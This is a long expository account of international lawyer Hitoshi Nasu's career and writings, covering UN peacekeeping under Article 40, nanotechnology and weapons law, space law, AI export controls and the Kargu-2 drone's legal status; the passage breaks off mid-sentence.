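# Hitoshi Nasu: career and writings of an international lawyer, from UN peacekeeping to autonomous weapons

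## Education and the book on UN peacekeeping (to 2009)

Hitoshi Nasu is an international lawyer and a law professor at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers, who writes on international security law, the law of armed conflict and the law of weapons. Nasu took two degrees in Japan and two more at the University of Sydney, including a doctorate that was under way by 2004. Nasu taught law at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra from 2007 to 2017, was a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, in England, from about 2018, and has taught at West Point since 2021. The academy's staff page *Hitoshi Nasu* lists Nasu as a member of its Lieber Institute for Law and Warfare and its Robotic Research Center.

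Nasu has worked with two bodies of law throughout his career. The first, the UN Charter, bans states from using force against each other except in self-defence or when the Security Council, the UN's fifteen-member organ for peace and security, authorises it. Under Article 40, the Council can also take the milder step of calling on the parties to a conflict to accept provisional measures such as a ceasefire. The second, the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties may fight once a conflict exists, whoever started it. A state that goes to war lawfully can therefore still break the law in how it fights.

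The central rule of the law of armed conflict is distinction, the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects, not civilians. The law also forbids attacks on fighters who are hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through wounds, sickness, capture or surrender. New weapons come under the same law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a weapons review, in which a state checks whether a new weapon is lawful before using it. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human input. Rules of engagement are orders on when and how armed forces may use force. They combine legal limits with policy, so they can be stricter than the law.

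### From political science to the Security Council

Nasu earned a BA and an MA at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, both in political science according to AbeBooks' author biography *Hitoshi Nasu*, and then a Master of International Law and a PhD at Sydney. Nasu held the doctorate by January 2009, when the publisher Brill published *International Law on Peacekeeping* (2009) with an author note that mentions it. That note and the West Point and AbeBooks biographies don't give the thesis's title or year, or state that the book grew out of it. However, an article that Nasu published as a doctoral candidate already contains some of the book's historical account and its main complaint, which suggests that the book probably did grow out of the thesis, at least in part.

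*Investigation Proprio Motu for the Maintenance of International Peace and Security* (Nasu, 2004) is about a neglected power of the Security Council. Article 34 of the UN Charter lets the Council investigate a dispute or situation to find out whether it is likely to endanger peace. Nasu argued that the Council can open such an investigation on its own initiative (*proprio motu*). States must then accept it, because Article 25 binds them to the Council's decisions. The Council used this power actively in the UN's first years. According to Nasu, it had not ordered an investigation in the strict sense since the 1960s, although it had sent looser fact-finding missions.

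After the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, the UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo on Libya, relying on American and British inquiries whose evidence, Nasu noted, never became public. Nasu argued that if the Council had sent its own investigators first, other states would have been more likely to regard its resolutions as fair, and the investigation would have acted as a "quasi-judicial control" on the Council.

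Nasu ended with the wider criticism that the Council had come to rely mostly on either non-binding recommendations or full enforcement. Nasu blamed a rigid reading of the Charter, under which a binding "decision" could only mean an enforcement measure. The Charter allows many measures between the two, and one of Nasu's examples was a decision to set up a peacekeeping operation.

### The argument from Article 40

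The 2009 book, subtitled *A Study of Article 40 of the UN Charter*, is about that middle ground. After the Cold War the Council invoked Chapter VII, the part of the Charter on coercive measures, far more often than before. Nasu was among those who suspected that it was resorting to coercion because it had failed to keep conflicts from getting worse, though many observers took the increase as a sign that the Council was working well. Nasu wanted the Council to act earlier and more flexibly, which raised the legal question of where it would get the power to do so.

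The word "peacekeeping" does not appear in the UN Charter, although the UN has had military observers in the field since the 1940s. Chapter VI covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, and Chapter VII allows coercion when peaceful methods fail, according to the entry *Peacekeeping* in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

Nasu looked for the origins of the practice in the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. Article 11 of the League's Covenant made any war or threat of war a concern of the whole League, which was to take whatever action seemed wise and effective to safeguard peace. The drafters did not have observers or investigators in mind, but the League came to use them in practice, as the 2004 article describes. On 19 October 1925, Greek and Bulgarian frontier soldiers exchanged fire, each side blaming the other, and Greek troops advanced into Bulgaria. Bulgaria appealed to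 the League Council, which confirmed that hostilities had ceased and then set up a commission of enquiry to establish the facts and determine responsibility. Both governments accepted the solution the Council based on the commission's report.

Until 1925 the League's reformers worked mainly on defining aggression and strengthening sanctions, but after that they turned to prevention. A 1928 memorandum to a League committee suggested that the League Council could step into any conflict that threatened to disturb international peace, even without a threat of war, though it could send a commission only with the consent of the state concerned. A 1931 convention would have made the Council's interim measures binding on the states that joined, but it received only four of the ten ratifications or accessions it needed.

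In the book, Nasu links this practice to Article 40 of the UN Charter, under which the Security Council may call on the parties to comply with provisional measures before it recommends a settlement or decides on sanctions or force. The measures are meant "to prevent an aggravation of the situation" and must not prejudice the rights, claims or position of either side. The Council must take account of a failure to comply. Nasu applies the term "provisional measures" to calls for a ceasefire, peace observation, peacekeeping forces, the provisional administration of territory and preventive arms embargoes.

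Nasu argues that Article 40 of the UN Charter is both the primary legal basis for peacekeeping and the source of the legal restraints on it. A mission based on Article 40 must therefore aim to keep the conflict from getting worse, must remain provisional, and must not decide who is in the right. Nasu devotes a chapter to impartiality, including the difficult case of civil war, where the Charter's rule against UN intervention in a state's domestic affairs is also relevant.

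During the 1947 war between the Netherlands and the Indonesian Republic, for example, the Council called on both sides on 1 August to cease hostilities at once and to settle their dispute by arbitration or other peaceful means. In Nasu's scheme, this is a call for a ceasefire. Within weeks, military observers were in Indonesia to check whether the fighting had stopped, which is peace observation. Some were Australian, and *Australia and Peacekeeping* (2014) dates the start of Australian peacekeeping to that September. Neither measure settled who should govern the islands, so both sides kept their claims. If the truce had needed troops between the lines, the Council could have added a force as a further provisional measure. If one side had ignored the call, the Council could have taken that into account when considering sanctions.

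Nasu analyses the law on peacekeepers' use of force at several levels. The conceptual level concerns peace enforcement, which Parliament of Australia (2008) described as operations that allow force beyond self-defence and do not require the host state's consent. The strategic level concerns the right of self-defence. The tactical level concerns rules of engagement, which turn a general power to use force into instructions for individual soldiers. These rules take up one section of one chapter, but Nasu returned to them years later when writing about autonomous weapons. In the book's opening lines, Nasu counts the development of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction among the threats that make the control of armed conflict urgent.

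### A duty to act

Nasu says that the Council may direct peacekeeping measures, and the book suggests that in some circumstances it may have to. The background to this claim is Nasu's 2007 article on the Lebanon war, *The Responsibility to React?*, in the journal *International Peacekeeping*.

In 1978, according to *'Change Direction' 2006*, the UN Security Council called on Israel to withdraw from southern Lebanon and created a force, UNIFIL, to monitor the withdrawal. The force was still there in July 2006, when Israel began what Nasu counted as its third large-scale incursion into the area. On 11 August the Council adopted Resolution 1701, which combined a ceasefire with a stronger UN force. The fighting between Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, lasted 33 days. Security Council Report's *Special Research Report No. 6* (2006) put the dead at 1,187 in Lebanon and 160 in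 Israel, and the displaced at about a million Lebanese and 300,000 Israelis.

Nasu objected to the delay. Member states had been calling for a more responsive Council, and support was growing for the "responsibility to protect", the idea that each state must protect its people from mass atrocities and that other states should act through the UN when it fails. Article 24(1) of the Charter gives the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security, and Nasu argued that these words were acquiring legal weight. Nasu wrote that the Council had a "responsibility deficit disorder" and proposed that it change its attitude and culture and treat peacekeeping as a normal part of its security policy.

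It is unclear what a legal duty to act could mean for the Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a decision. Nasu worked on this question for some years and treated it most fully after the book, in *The UN Security Council's Responsibility and the "Responsibility to Protect"* (2011), which distinguishes several possible meanings of "responsibility" in Article 24(1). The word can define the limits of the Council's jurisdiction, so that action unconnected with peace and security is arguably void, a subject Nasu had treated earlier in *Chapter VII Powers and the Rule of Law*. It can describe the Council's political role as a manager of conflicts. Or it can mean an obligation that the Council breaches by failing to act when it should.

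To explain the obligation, Nasu borrowed the legal philosopher Peter Cane's notion of prospective responsibility, a duty to bring about a good outcome or prevent a bad one that leaves the choice of means open. This fits the Council's wide discretion fairly well, but it makes it hard to tell when the Council has broken the duty. Nasu acknowledged this problem for the responsibility to protect, writing that without a clear standard of conduct there can be no legal assessment of whether the international community has met it. The claim that the Council may be *required* to keep the peace therefore looks like the part of the book's argument most open to challenge.

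It also explains why the book ends with the question of control. Nasu considers political control, control by courts and self-regulation, and suggests that self-regulation procedures would make the Council more accountable for how it directs peacekeeping. The 2004 discussion of Lockerbie indicates how such a procedure could work. If the Council orders an impartial investigation before it acts, it gives others a basis for judging its decision. Nasu's *Who Guards the Guardian?*, a chapter in a volume on sanctions, pursues the similar idea of regulating Chapter VII powers through dialogue. The weakness of self-regulation is that it depends on the willingness of the body it is meant to restrain, and that willingness had been lacking over Lebanon.

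### Rival accounts and reception

Other lawyers find the legal basis of peacekeeping elsewhere. It is often said to fall under an imaginary "Chapter VI½", between the Charter's chapters on peaceful settlement and coercion. Gareth Evans, as Australia's foreign minister, rejected this shorthand and held that peacekeeping is based on Chapter VI itself, as one of the "other peaceful means" of settlement that Article 33 leaves open to the parties. *Peacekeeping and Peacemaking* (1995), which reports Evans's view, relies instead on what amounts to a theory of implied powers: the UN may do things that the Charter does not mention if they fulfil its purposes. This test would justify almost any well-meant mission, and it contains none of the limits that Nasu derives from Article 40.

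Michael Wood and Eran Sthoeger give the most direct reply to Nasu in *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force*, a chapter of their book *The UN Security Council and International Law*. They note that Boutros Boutros-Ghali, as UN Secretary-General, also described peacekeeping as a provisional measure under Article 40, but they disagree with both. In their view, classic peacekeepers enter a country with its consent, so the Council needs no coercive power to send them and a recommendation under Chapter VI is enough. Where the Council authorises peacekeepers to use force beyond self-defence, Wood and Sthoeger find the authority in Article 42, the Charter's provision on military action.

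They also object that peacekeeping missions can last for decades, whereas Article 40 measures are meant as quick steps while the Council deliberates. An international criminal tribunal has called such measures a "holding operation". A defender of Nasu could answer that "provisional" concerns the parties' rights, however long the measure lasts, since a force can patrol a ceasefire line for thirty years without deciding who owns the land on either side. But Article 40 covers what the Council may do *before* it turns to other measures, which suggests something brief. On arms embargoes, Wood and Sthoeger seem to have the stronger argument. If an embargo is provisional because it is a stopgap, then nearly every sanction is provisional, and Article 41 already covers the interruption of economic relations.

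There is a separate dispute about whether Article 40 measures are binding. The text gives some reason to think they are not, since Article 40 lets the Council "call upon" the parties, which is normally the language of request in UN documents, and Article 39 mentions binding measures under Articles 41 and 42 but not Article 40. But some writers point out that Article 40 would be redundant if it allowed only requests, because the Council can already make those under Chapter VI.

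The Council's practice supports the view that measures under Article 40 can be binding. Members removed the references to Articles 39 and 40 from the 1947 resolution on Indonesia before adopting it, then disagreed about its legal basis. The United States argued that it came under Article 40 and therefore bound the parties. Opponents denied that it came under Article 40, which suggests they accepted that such a measure would have been binding. In July 1948 the Council "ordered" a ceasefire in Palestine under Article 40 and gave the parties in Jerusalem twenty-four hours to comply. In 2006 it expressly invoked Article 40 to make Iran's suspension of nuclear work mandatory. The question matters less than one might expect, because the Council could decide on the same measures under Article 41.

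Timing is a more awkward problem for Nasu. Wood and Sthoeger maintain that the Council can use Article 40 only after it has found, under Article 39, that a state has committed aggression or that the peace is broken or under threat. They admit possible exceptions, such as the ceasefires the Council demanded without such a finding between India and Pakistan in 1965 and in the Six-Day War of 1967. If they are right about the general rule, the Council can use Article 40 only once a conflict is fairly serious, which makes it less useful for the early action Nasu wanted.

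Even so, they list the book among the three works to consult on Article 40. *International Peace and Security*, a research guide from the Peace Palace Library, a law library in The Hague, includes the book among its reference works. The ANU's research portal records modest citation counts from the Scopus database, 21 for the book and 13 for the Lebanon article.

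## The Australian National University and the turn to military technology (2007 to 2017)

Author notes on Nasu's articles list him as a lecturer at ANU in 2010, a senior lecturer by 2012 and an associate professor by 2016. He also co-directed two ANU bodies, the Centre for Military and Security Law and the Australian Network for Japanese Law, according to the Lieber Institute's *Prof Hitoshi Nasu*.

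Nasu began working on military technology in 2009, the year his peacekeeping book came out. In a profile for the University of Exeter, he recalls starting "without any background in science at all" and having "a series of almost incomprehensible conversations with scientists" before the legal questions became clear. His subject was nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre. This was his first major funded project, supported by the Australian Research Council, a public funding body, under its Discovery scheme (grant DP110102637).

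Nasu's main collaborator was Thomas Faunce, an associate professor in both the law college and the medical school at ANU, who had already written about the safety of nanoparticles in sunscreens. In 2009 they published an article on UNESCO's declaration on bioethics and human rights. Between 2010 and 2013 they published four articles on nanotechnology: one on weapons, two on European regulation, and one on energy in Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident.

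### The 2010 case for regulating nano-weapons

In *Nanotechnology and the International Law of Weaponry*, Nasu and Faunce (2010) defined nano-weapons as nanotechnology-based devices for harming people, along with any weapon whose lethality depends on nanoscale effects. Most of their examples were improvements on familiar weapons, such as lighter and faster missiles, more accurate shells, and metal-free small arms. They treated tiny combat robots and miniature fusion bombs as highly speculative.

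Much of their concern was about health. A substance divided into nanoparticles has far more surface area for its mass, which can make it more reactive and help it persist in the body. Toxicologists therefore can't infer its risks from those of the same substance in bulk, and in 2010 nobody had yet published the crucial long-term studies on animals.

Nasu and Faunce found fault with both the treaties and the customary law that might apply. Treaties on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions, tend to define the weapons they ban narrowly, and their drafters did not have nanotechnology in mind. The treaties also bind only the states that join them. Customary law, which grows out of what states do, can bind the others, but a weapon that has just appeared has no record of state practice.

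The general principles of the law of armed conflict, by contrast, cover every weapon but are vague. One forbids weapons that strike fighters and civilians indiscriminately. Another, more relevant to nano-weapons, forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. On the dominant view, a reviewer weighs the injury against the military need for the weapon. On a rival view, the reviewer considers only whether the injury exceeds what it takes to put a soldier out of action. Lawyers also disagree about whether to judge a weapon by its designers' purpose or by its expected effects. In the late 1990s the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported a project to settle the matter with medical baselines for injury, but governments and experts strongly opposed it.

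Nasu and Faunce's main example was a bomb called Dense Inert Metal Explosive, or DIME. The US Air Force developed it to kill within a small area, for use against targets hiding among civilians. Its carbon-fibre case breaks into harmless fibres, and the blast throws out hot tungsten powder. The air slows the powder so quickly that the lethal range is only about four metres. Press reports alleged that Israel used such bombs in Gaza and southern Lebanon in 2006 and in Gaza again in 2009. It is uncertain whether the powder is fine enough to make DIME a nano-weapon.

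The bomb's short range counts in its favour under the rule against indiscriminate weapons. But a 1980 protocol, to which Israel is a party, bans weapons whose primary effect is to injure with fragments that X-rays can't detect in the body. Read literally, the protocol may allow DIME, because an X-ray could in principle show the tungsten grains. Nasu and Faunce gave more weight to the protocol's purpose and to the difficulty of treating such wounds, which both point towards a ban. Later in the article they wrote of the bomb's "conspicuous illegality" under the protocol. That seems too strong, since they described the bomb's primary effect as blast, while the protocol is about fragments.

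Whether DIME violates the rule on unnecessary suffering depends on the test used. If the test is whether a weapon injures soldiers more than is needed to disable them, wounds that surgeons can't clean count heavily against DIME, as does the risk of cancer. (In a 2005 experiment by John Kalinich and colleagues, tungsten-alloy pellets embedded in rats rapidly produced aggressive tumours.) But if the reviewer weighs injury against military need, the attacker can argue that the bomb spares bystanders in a crowded city.

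The weapons review required by Article 36 is supposed to resolve such questions. According to Nasu and Faunce, state practice was patchy, and even where a formal procedure existed, a handful of defence ministry experts did the work and published little. They wanted to apply the precautionary principle from environmental law, which would make the armed forces show that a new weapon was safe enough instead of leaving its potential victims to prove harm. They discussed several ways to do this:

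- clearer guidance for Article 36 reviews, with uniform reporting so that outside groups could follow them
- a transnational body, open to scientists and interest groups, to train reviewers and coordinate policy among willing states
- a technical secretariat of scientific organisations that could penalise researchers who ignored agreed guidelines
- a non-binding declaration on the ethics of military nanotechnology, similar to UNESCO's on bioethics

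They doubted that states would agree to a treaty banning nano-weapons, because of military secrecy, unsettled science and the technology's many civilian uses. The same obstacles apply to some of their proposals. They conceded that states were highly unlikely to accept independent international scrutiny, and they left open which model would work best. Improving Article 36 reviews looks like the most realistic option, since many states already have a duty to conduct them.

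### Ordinary bombs and nanomaterials (2012)

*Nanotechnology and challenges to international humanitarian law* (Nasu 2012) turned from nano-weapons to targets that contain nanomaterials. Builders were starting to use these materials in insulation, paint and self-cleaning glass, and engineers expected to use them widely in solar power plants. An ordinary bomb or a fire could release toxic particles from any of these, so civilian use of nanomaterials might expose more people to the particles in wartime than nano-weapons would.

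Suppose an air force wants to bomb a solar plant that powers an enemy base. The plant is a lawful target if its destruction offers a definite military advantage. Additional Protocol I gives special protection to dams, dykes and nuclear power stations because of what an attack might release, but not to solar plants. The commander must still apply the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Nasu found no clear answer on whether an illness that appears years later counts as harm, or on how much the commander must know about disputed toxicology. A separate rule bans severe damage to the natural environment, but only if the damage is also widespread and long-term, which is hard to establish.

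Nasu also considered camouflage that would make soldiers invisible to the naked eye, night-vision equipment and heat sensors. Hiding is a lawful ruse of war. But if invisible soldiers fire from among civilians, the other side can only shoot back in their general direction, which makes the rule of distinction very hard to respect.

Nasu again thought a preventive treaty unlikely, and looked instead to peacetime regulators of nanomaterials. Additional Protocol I requires states to take feasible precautions to protect their own civilians from the effects of attacks, but regulators rarely think about war. Nasu pointed to the cancers linked to dust from the buildings that collapsed in New York on 11 September 2001. *Nano-Safety or Nano-Security* (Nasu and Faunce, 2012) reassessed Europe's nanotechnology rules from the standpoint of international security law. The ICRC published Nasu's article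 on humanitarian law in its journal and also interviewed Nasu about it.

### A wider book on new technologies (2014)

Nasu then edited *New Technologies and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2014) with Rob McLaughlin, an associate professor at ANU. In the book, scholars and practitioners write about information technology, space technology, nanotechnology and robotics. Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College, a leading writer on the law of armed conflict, contributed the foreword.

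Nasu wrote the chapter on nanotechnology and McLaughlin the one on unmanned naval vehicles. Jeffrey Thurnher examined autonomous weapon systems, which later became one of Nasu's main subjects. In 2015 Nasu wrote that it would be decades before such systems could comply with the law on targeting.

### From gaps to a paradox (2015)

By 2015 Nasu viewed the existing law much more favourably. In *Nanotechnology and the Future of the Law of Weaponry* (Nasu 2015), he concluded that there was "no legal gap or loophole" that nanotechnology could be used to exploit. The legal scholar Robert Pinson had argued that the Biological Weapons Convention covers only living organisms and their products, which would leave out synthetic toxins. Nasu replied that the convention covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", and that Sweden had proposed a broad definition in 1971 to avoid such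 a loophole. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers any chemical that kills, incapacitates or permanently harms by acting on life processes, whether or not the treaty lists it. Both conventions allow peaceful uses, and the chemical one also allows use for law enforcement.

Nasu now thought nanotechnology was much more likely to make weapons precise than indiscriminate. The rule on unnecessary suffering was still hard to apply, but he thought lawyers could deal with this by interpreting the rule, without changing it.

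Nasu called the new problem the "weapons law paradox". A treaty reflects what states agreed at a particular time, and technology can remove the reasons for that agreement. In 1899 states banned expanding bullets in war because of the wounds they cause. Police forces now often prefer them because they tend to stay in the target's body instead of passing through and hitting a bystander. A treaty may therefore continue to ban a weapon that no longer violates the general principles of weapons law, while no specific treaty covers another weapon that does.

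Nasu's main example was a miniature drone that can find one enemy fighter. If it injects a drug that knocks the fighter out for an hour, the attacker violates the Chemical Weapons Convention. If it kills the fighter by detonating a small explosive just above their head, the attack is lawful. Neither attack endangers civilians.

Nasu explained this by separating two meanings of "humanity" in the law: sparing civilians, and sparing fighters from needless suffering and certain ways of dying. In Nasu's account, states banned asphyxiating gas in 1899 mainly because it was cruel to soldiers, but they banned chemical weapons in the 1990s mainly out of concern for civilians, a concern that precise delivery might remove. As weapons become more precise, Nasu expected the debate to shift from civilian casualties to acceptable ways of disabling an enemy.

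Nasu did not propose relaxing the chemical ban, and left states to decide whether to keep it intact. There is a good case for keeping it intact. Exceptions for "humane" chemicals could erode a ban that works partly because it is simple, and such chemicals are hard to use safely. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an opiate into a Moscow theatre to free hostages held by Chechen separatists, and more than a hundred hostages died.

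Nasu's view of the prospects for a new treaty therefore changed little between 2010 and 2015, but by 2015 Nasu saw less need for one. In 2010 Nasu and Faunce wrote of "regulatory failure" and an urgent need for regulation. In 2015 Nasu saw no gap in the law, dropped the proposals for new oversight bodies, and was as interested in whether an existing ban was too broad as in whether the law was too weak. This may partly reflect the absence of Faunce, who had a background in health, and a different audience, since Nasu presented the 2015 research at a workshop hosted by the US Naval War College and the ICRC. Part of the earlier complaint survived in the paradox, however, because Nasu still accepted that some weapons might violate the general principles without any treaty to ban them.

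The field remained small. Article 36 (2017), a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, noted that writers on nanotechnology regulation had paid comparatively little attention to weapons.

### Peacekeeping, Asia and Japan

Nasu kept writing about peacekeeping. *Operationalizing the responsibility to protect in the context of civilian protection* (Nasu, 2011) and *Peacekeeping, civilian protection mandates and the responsibility to protect*, a chapter in a United Nations University Press volume, both concern the protection of civilians by UN peacekeepers.

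Nasu (2015), in *Institutional evolution in Africa and the 'peacekeeping institution'*, returned to the legal basis of peacekeeping, this time for African regional organisations. In the 1990s and early 2000s, several of them sent missions in response to urgent security problems, even where their founding treaties gave them no clear power to do so. Nasu accepted that peacekeeping might have become an "institution" with its own doctrines, such as consent and impartiality, but argued that an organisation still had to respect the limits of its own powers and procedures.

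According to the bookseller Alibris's author note, Nasu also co-edited books on human rights institutions in the Asia-Pacific (2011), disaster management in the region (2013) and the law of security institutions (2015).

Nasu's work on Japan concerned Article 9 of the constitution, which renounces war. In 2014 the cabinet of Prime Minister Shinzo Abe reinterpreted the article to permit collective self-defence, the defence of an ally under attack. Legislation passed in September 2015 allows Japan to use force when an attack on a close partner threatens Japan's survival. Nasu (2016), in *Japan's 2015 Security Legislation*, complained that the public debate focused so much on the constitution that it neglected international law. Nasu had already tried to interpret Article 9 in the light of international law in a 2004 paper.

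The neglect has practical consequences in what Japanese officials call grey-zone situations, which are neither clearly peace nor war. Japan's defence minister said in 2015 that Japanese forces could shoot down a missile fired at a US Navy ship during a combined operation. Japanese law treats this as law enforcement, but under the UN Charter it could be a use of armed force, which Japan would have to justify as self-defence. The International Court of Justice has held that only the gravest uses of force give rise to that right. Nasu noted that the court was dealing with armed bands sent across a border, and thought its judgment still allowed self-defence in a smaller clash with another state's regular forces. But Japanese law would require the government to declare that an armed attack had occurred before its forces could act in national self-defence, and Nasu expected political caution to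 make that difficult.

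## Exeter: from nanotechnology to artificial intelligence and attack drones (about 2018 to 2021)

Nasu left ANU in 2017 and became Professor of International Law at the University of Exeter, probably in January 2018. The *Name of Researchers* database, run by Nichibunken, a research centre in Kyoto, lists him as a professor from 8 January 2018 but doesn't name the university. He was at Exeter by August 2018.

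Nasu belonged to Exeter's Science, Culture and the Law group (SCuLE). Its members work on intellectual property, medicine, the environment and cultural heritage, according to its *About us* page, so weapons were an unusual subject there. His Exeter profile lists his interests as AI and robotics, legal defences against misinformation, and military activities in outer space.

### Space, the sea and the Naval War College

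From 5 to 9 August 2018, more than thirty specialists met at Exeter to begin the Woomera Manual, a statement of how existing international law applies to military operations in space. Nasu took a leading role in organising the meeting, according to the University of Exeter's *Global project on the law of military space operations launched at Exeter* (2018). Exeter founded the project with the universities of Adelaide, Nebraska and New South Wales (at Canberra). Kubo Mačák and Michael Schmitt, who had written the foreword to Nasu's 2014 book, also represented Exeter. The participants discussed weapons of mass destruction in space, the protection of civilian satellites and the limits of self-defence. According to the University of Adelaide's *The Woomera Manual*, they meant the manual to be a practical guide for states, armed forces and space companies, and hoped to encourage debate about how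 the law should develop.

In *A Threat or A Warning*, published in Just Security in 2020, Nasu and Schmitt applied this law to a suspected Russian weapons test. US officials said that on 15 July a Russian satellite had released a fast-moving projectile into orbit. Russia replied that a small craft had merely inspected one of its own satellites. Nasu and Schmitt treated the event as a weapons test. The Outer Space Treaty bans weapons tests on the Moon and other celestial bodies, and it bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but it doesn't stop a state from testing a conventional weapon in open space. The UN Charter forbids threats of force, but a state that shows it has a weapon makes such a threat only if it also communicates an intention to use force unlawfully.

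The remaining question was how Russia had conducted the test. The treaty requires states to consult others before an activity that might harmfully interfere with theirs, and to act with "due regard" for their interests. Navies announce a danger area before they test weapons at sea. By analogy, Nasu and Schmitt thought the United States and Britain could have argued that Russia had to take feasible steps to protect nearby satellites. They admitted that states rarely consult and that nobody knows exactly what due regard requires. A year later, Nasu reasoned similarly about drones, arguing that the law does not forbid the technology itself but limits how states may use it.

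During this period, the US Naval War College's Stockton Center for International Law appointed Nasu a non-resident senior fellow for two years. The University of Exeter's *Professor Nasu appointed as a Senior Fellow* says that the appointment formalised about a decade of joint events, and that Nasu had recently spoken at a US meeting about autonomous weapons at sea. He held the fellowship by July 2021, and the Lieber Institute still lists it alongside his West Point post.

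SCuLE's *Military Law* lists two related publications. In the chapter "Invisible Soldiers", Nasu returned to invisibility technology, this time asking when its use becomes perfidy, the betrayal of an enemy's trust in the protections of the law. In a 2020 article, Nasu and David Letts of ANU asked whether a lethal autonomous vessel is a warship, a torpedo or a naval mine, each of which comes under different rules.

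In *Human Degradation Technologies and International Law*, Aitken and Nasu (2018) turned to technologies that impair a person's senses or movement. These are designed to be non-lethal but can kill, depending on the victim's health, age or sex. No comprehensive treaty restricts them in peace or war.

### AI and the duty to ensure respect

Nasu's chapter on AI appeared in *Ensuring Respect for International Humanitarian Law*, a volume edited by Eve Massingham and Annabel McConnachie. Its subject is Article 1, common to all four Geneva Conventions, in which states undertake to respect the conventions and to "ensure respect" for them. The duty to ensure respect is one of due diligence, so a state must take reasonable steps to prevent violations. Nasu asked what steps a state can take when the technology is AI.

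In *What Lies Beneath*, Helen Stamp (2021), who researches autonomous vehicles and weapons at the University of Western Australia, reviewed the chapter. She had expected it to be mostly about autonomous weapons and welcomed its wider scope. Nasu observed that armed forces used to develop new technologies that companies then commercialised, whereas companies now usually develop AI first and armed forces adapt it. AI also has a "black box" problem, in that its statistical operations are too complicated for people to follow, so its output is hard to predict or explain.

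Nasu examined two practical tools, weapons reviews and export controls. Suppose a company sells software that picks out people in security-camera footage, and an army later uses it to help choose targets. The company had no duty to conduct a weapons review when it wrote the software. The army may not review weapons systematically, since few states do. If it does, its lawyers may decide that software for sorting images is not a "weapon, means or method of warfare" and so falls outside Article 36. Even if the army installs the software in a drone and reviews the drone, the reviewers consider the broad circumstances in which they expect forces to use the weapon, and may never examine the software separately.

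The Arms Trade Treaty requires a state to consider, before it exports arms, whether the buyer might use them to violate the law of armed conflict, but it barely addresses AI. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which a group of states coordinate export controls, covers some algorithms. However, the University of Exeter's *Prof Hitoshi Nasu contributes chapter on artificial intelligence and international humanitarian law* reports Nasu's objection that such controls usually serve national security, not the law of armed conflict. A government may therefore approve a sale to an ally that is likely to misuse the product.

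Nasu concluded that states lack adequate means of fulfilling their duty to ensure respect when a technology was not developed to cause injury but is "capable of application that facilitates a serious violation". He was criticising how states carry out an existing duty, which is a narrower complaint than the one he and Faunce made about nano-weapons in 2010.

Stamp thought Nasu should have considered research on explainable AI and on tracing human decisions through a system's development. If companies kept records of how they designed and trained a system, a weapons reviewer could consult those records years later. That seems a useful addition, though commercial secrecy would be an obstacle, as Stamp recognised. A later article, *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, also covers the period before deployment, and discusses a state's responsibility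 for failing to ensure that the AI systems it develops or acquires comply with the law.

### What the UN panel reported about Libya

In 2020 forces of Libya's UN-backed government, with Turkish support, broke out of Tripoli and drove back the troops of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar. A UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 that unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down" retreating troops and supply convoys (United Nations, 2021). The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a four-rotor loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area until it finds a target and then destroys itself in the attack. The panel said the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

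The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or that one had attacked without supervision. Because of the word "or", readers can't tell which weapons carried out which attacks. The phrase "significant casualties" caused further confusion. James Vincent of The Verge took it to mean Haftar's troops, but in the UN report it appears to mean their air-defence missile systems. Rešlová reprints Vincent's article for students in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The panel's annex on the Kargu-2 is a single infographic.

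Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* nevertheless treated the use of autonomous weapons as established. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), said it was impossible to tell whether the strike was autonomous, partly because an autonomous drone looks the same from the ground as one under human control.

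According to the EurAsian Times, STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone attacks autonomously and said that an operator must press a button and can cancel the attack at any time before the strike. İsmail Demir, who headed Turkey's defence procurement agency, also rejected the allegation, saying in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that the Turkish forces have a clear procedure for the final order. But Bode and Watts (2023) point out in *Loitering munitions* that before the UN report STM had advertised the Kargu-2 as having "both autonomous and manual modes". STM's denial is therefore better evidence of how the company wanted people to see the drone than of what it could do. How operators used it in Libya remains unknown.

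### The Kargu-2 and the law of targeting

The Lieber Institute published Nasu's analysis, *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone*, on 10 June 2021, while newspapers were debating whether a robot had killed a person for the first time. Nasu thought that debate "misguided" from a humanitarian point of view. Armed forces have good reason to ask whether the drone worked offline, but a death would not show whether anyone broke the law. Fighters may lawfully kill enemy fighters, and an attack on civilians is unlawful even if it misses. Nasu asked instead whether the drone could comply with the law of armed conflict, and whether commanders had used it lawfully in the circumstances. He answered in general terms and did not judge whether anyone had broken the law in Libya.

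The Kargu-2 targets people and explodes close to them, which limits the damage to anyone else. Nasu therefore put distinction ahead of proportionality, which he thought relevant only if forces used the drone in heavily populated areas. (This depends on the warhead. Bode and Watts note that the Kargu-2 can apparently also carry a thermobaric one, a type that can affect a wide area.)

The drone uses machine learning to classify objects in its camera images. Training it on uniforms and other signs of membership in an armed group may help it recognise lawful targets. In a civil war, however, fighters often wear civilian clothes. Civilians can also be lawful targets, but only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and it is hard to detect from camera images when that begins or ends. Adding a weapons detector helps, but it may lead the drone to attack farmers who carry rifles to defend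 their land. Nasu also mentioned SKYNET, a US National Security Agency project that tried to identify targets from behaviour such as mobile phone use, with disappointing results.

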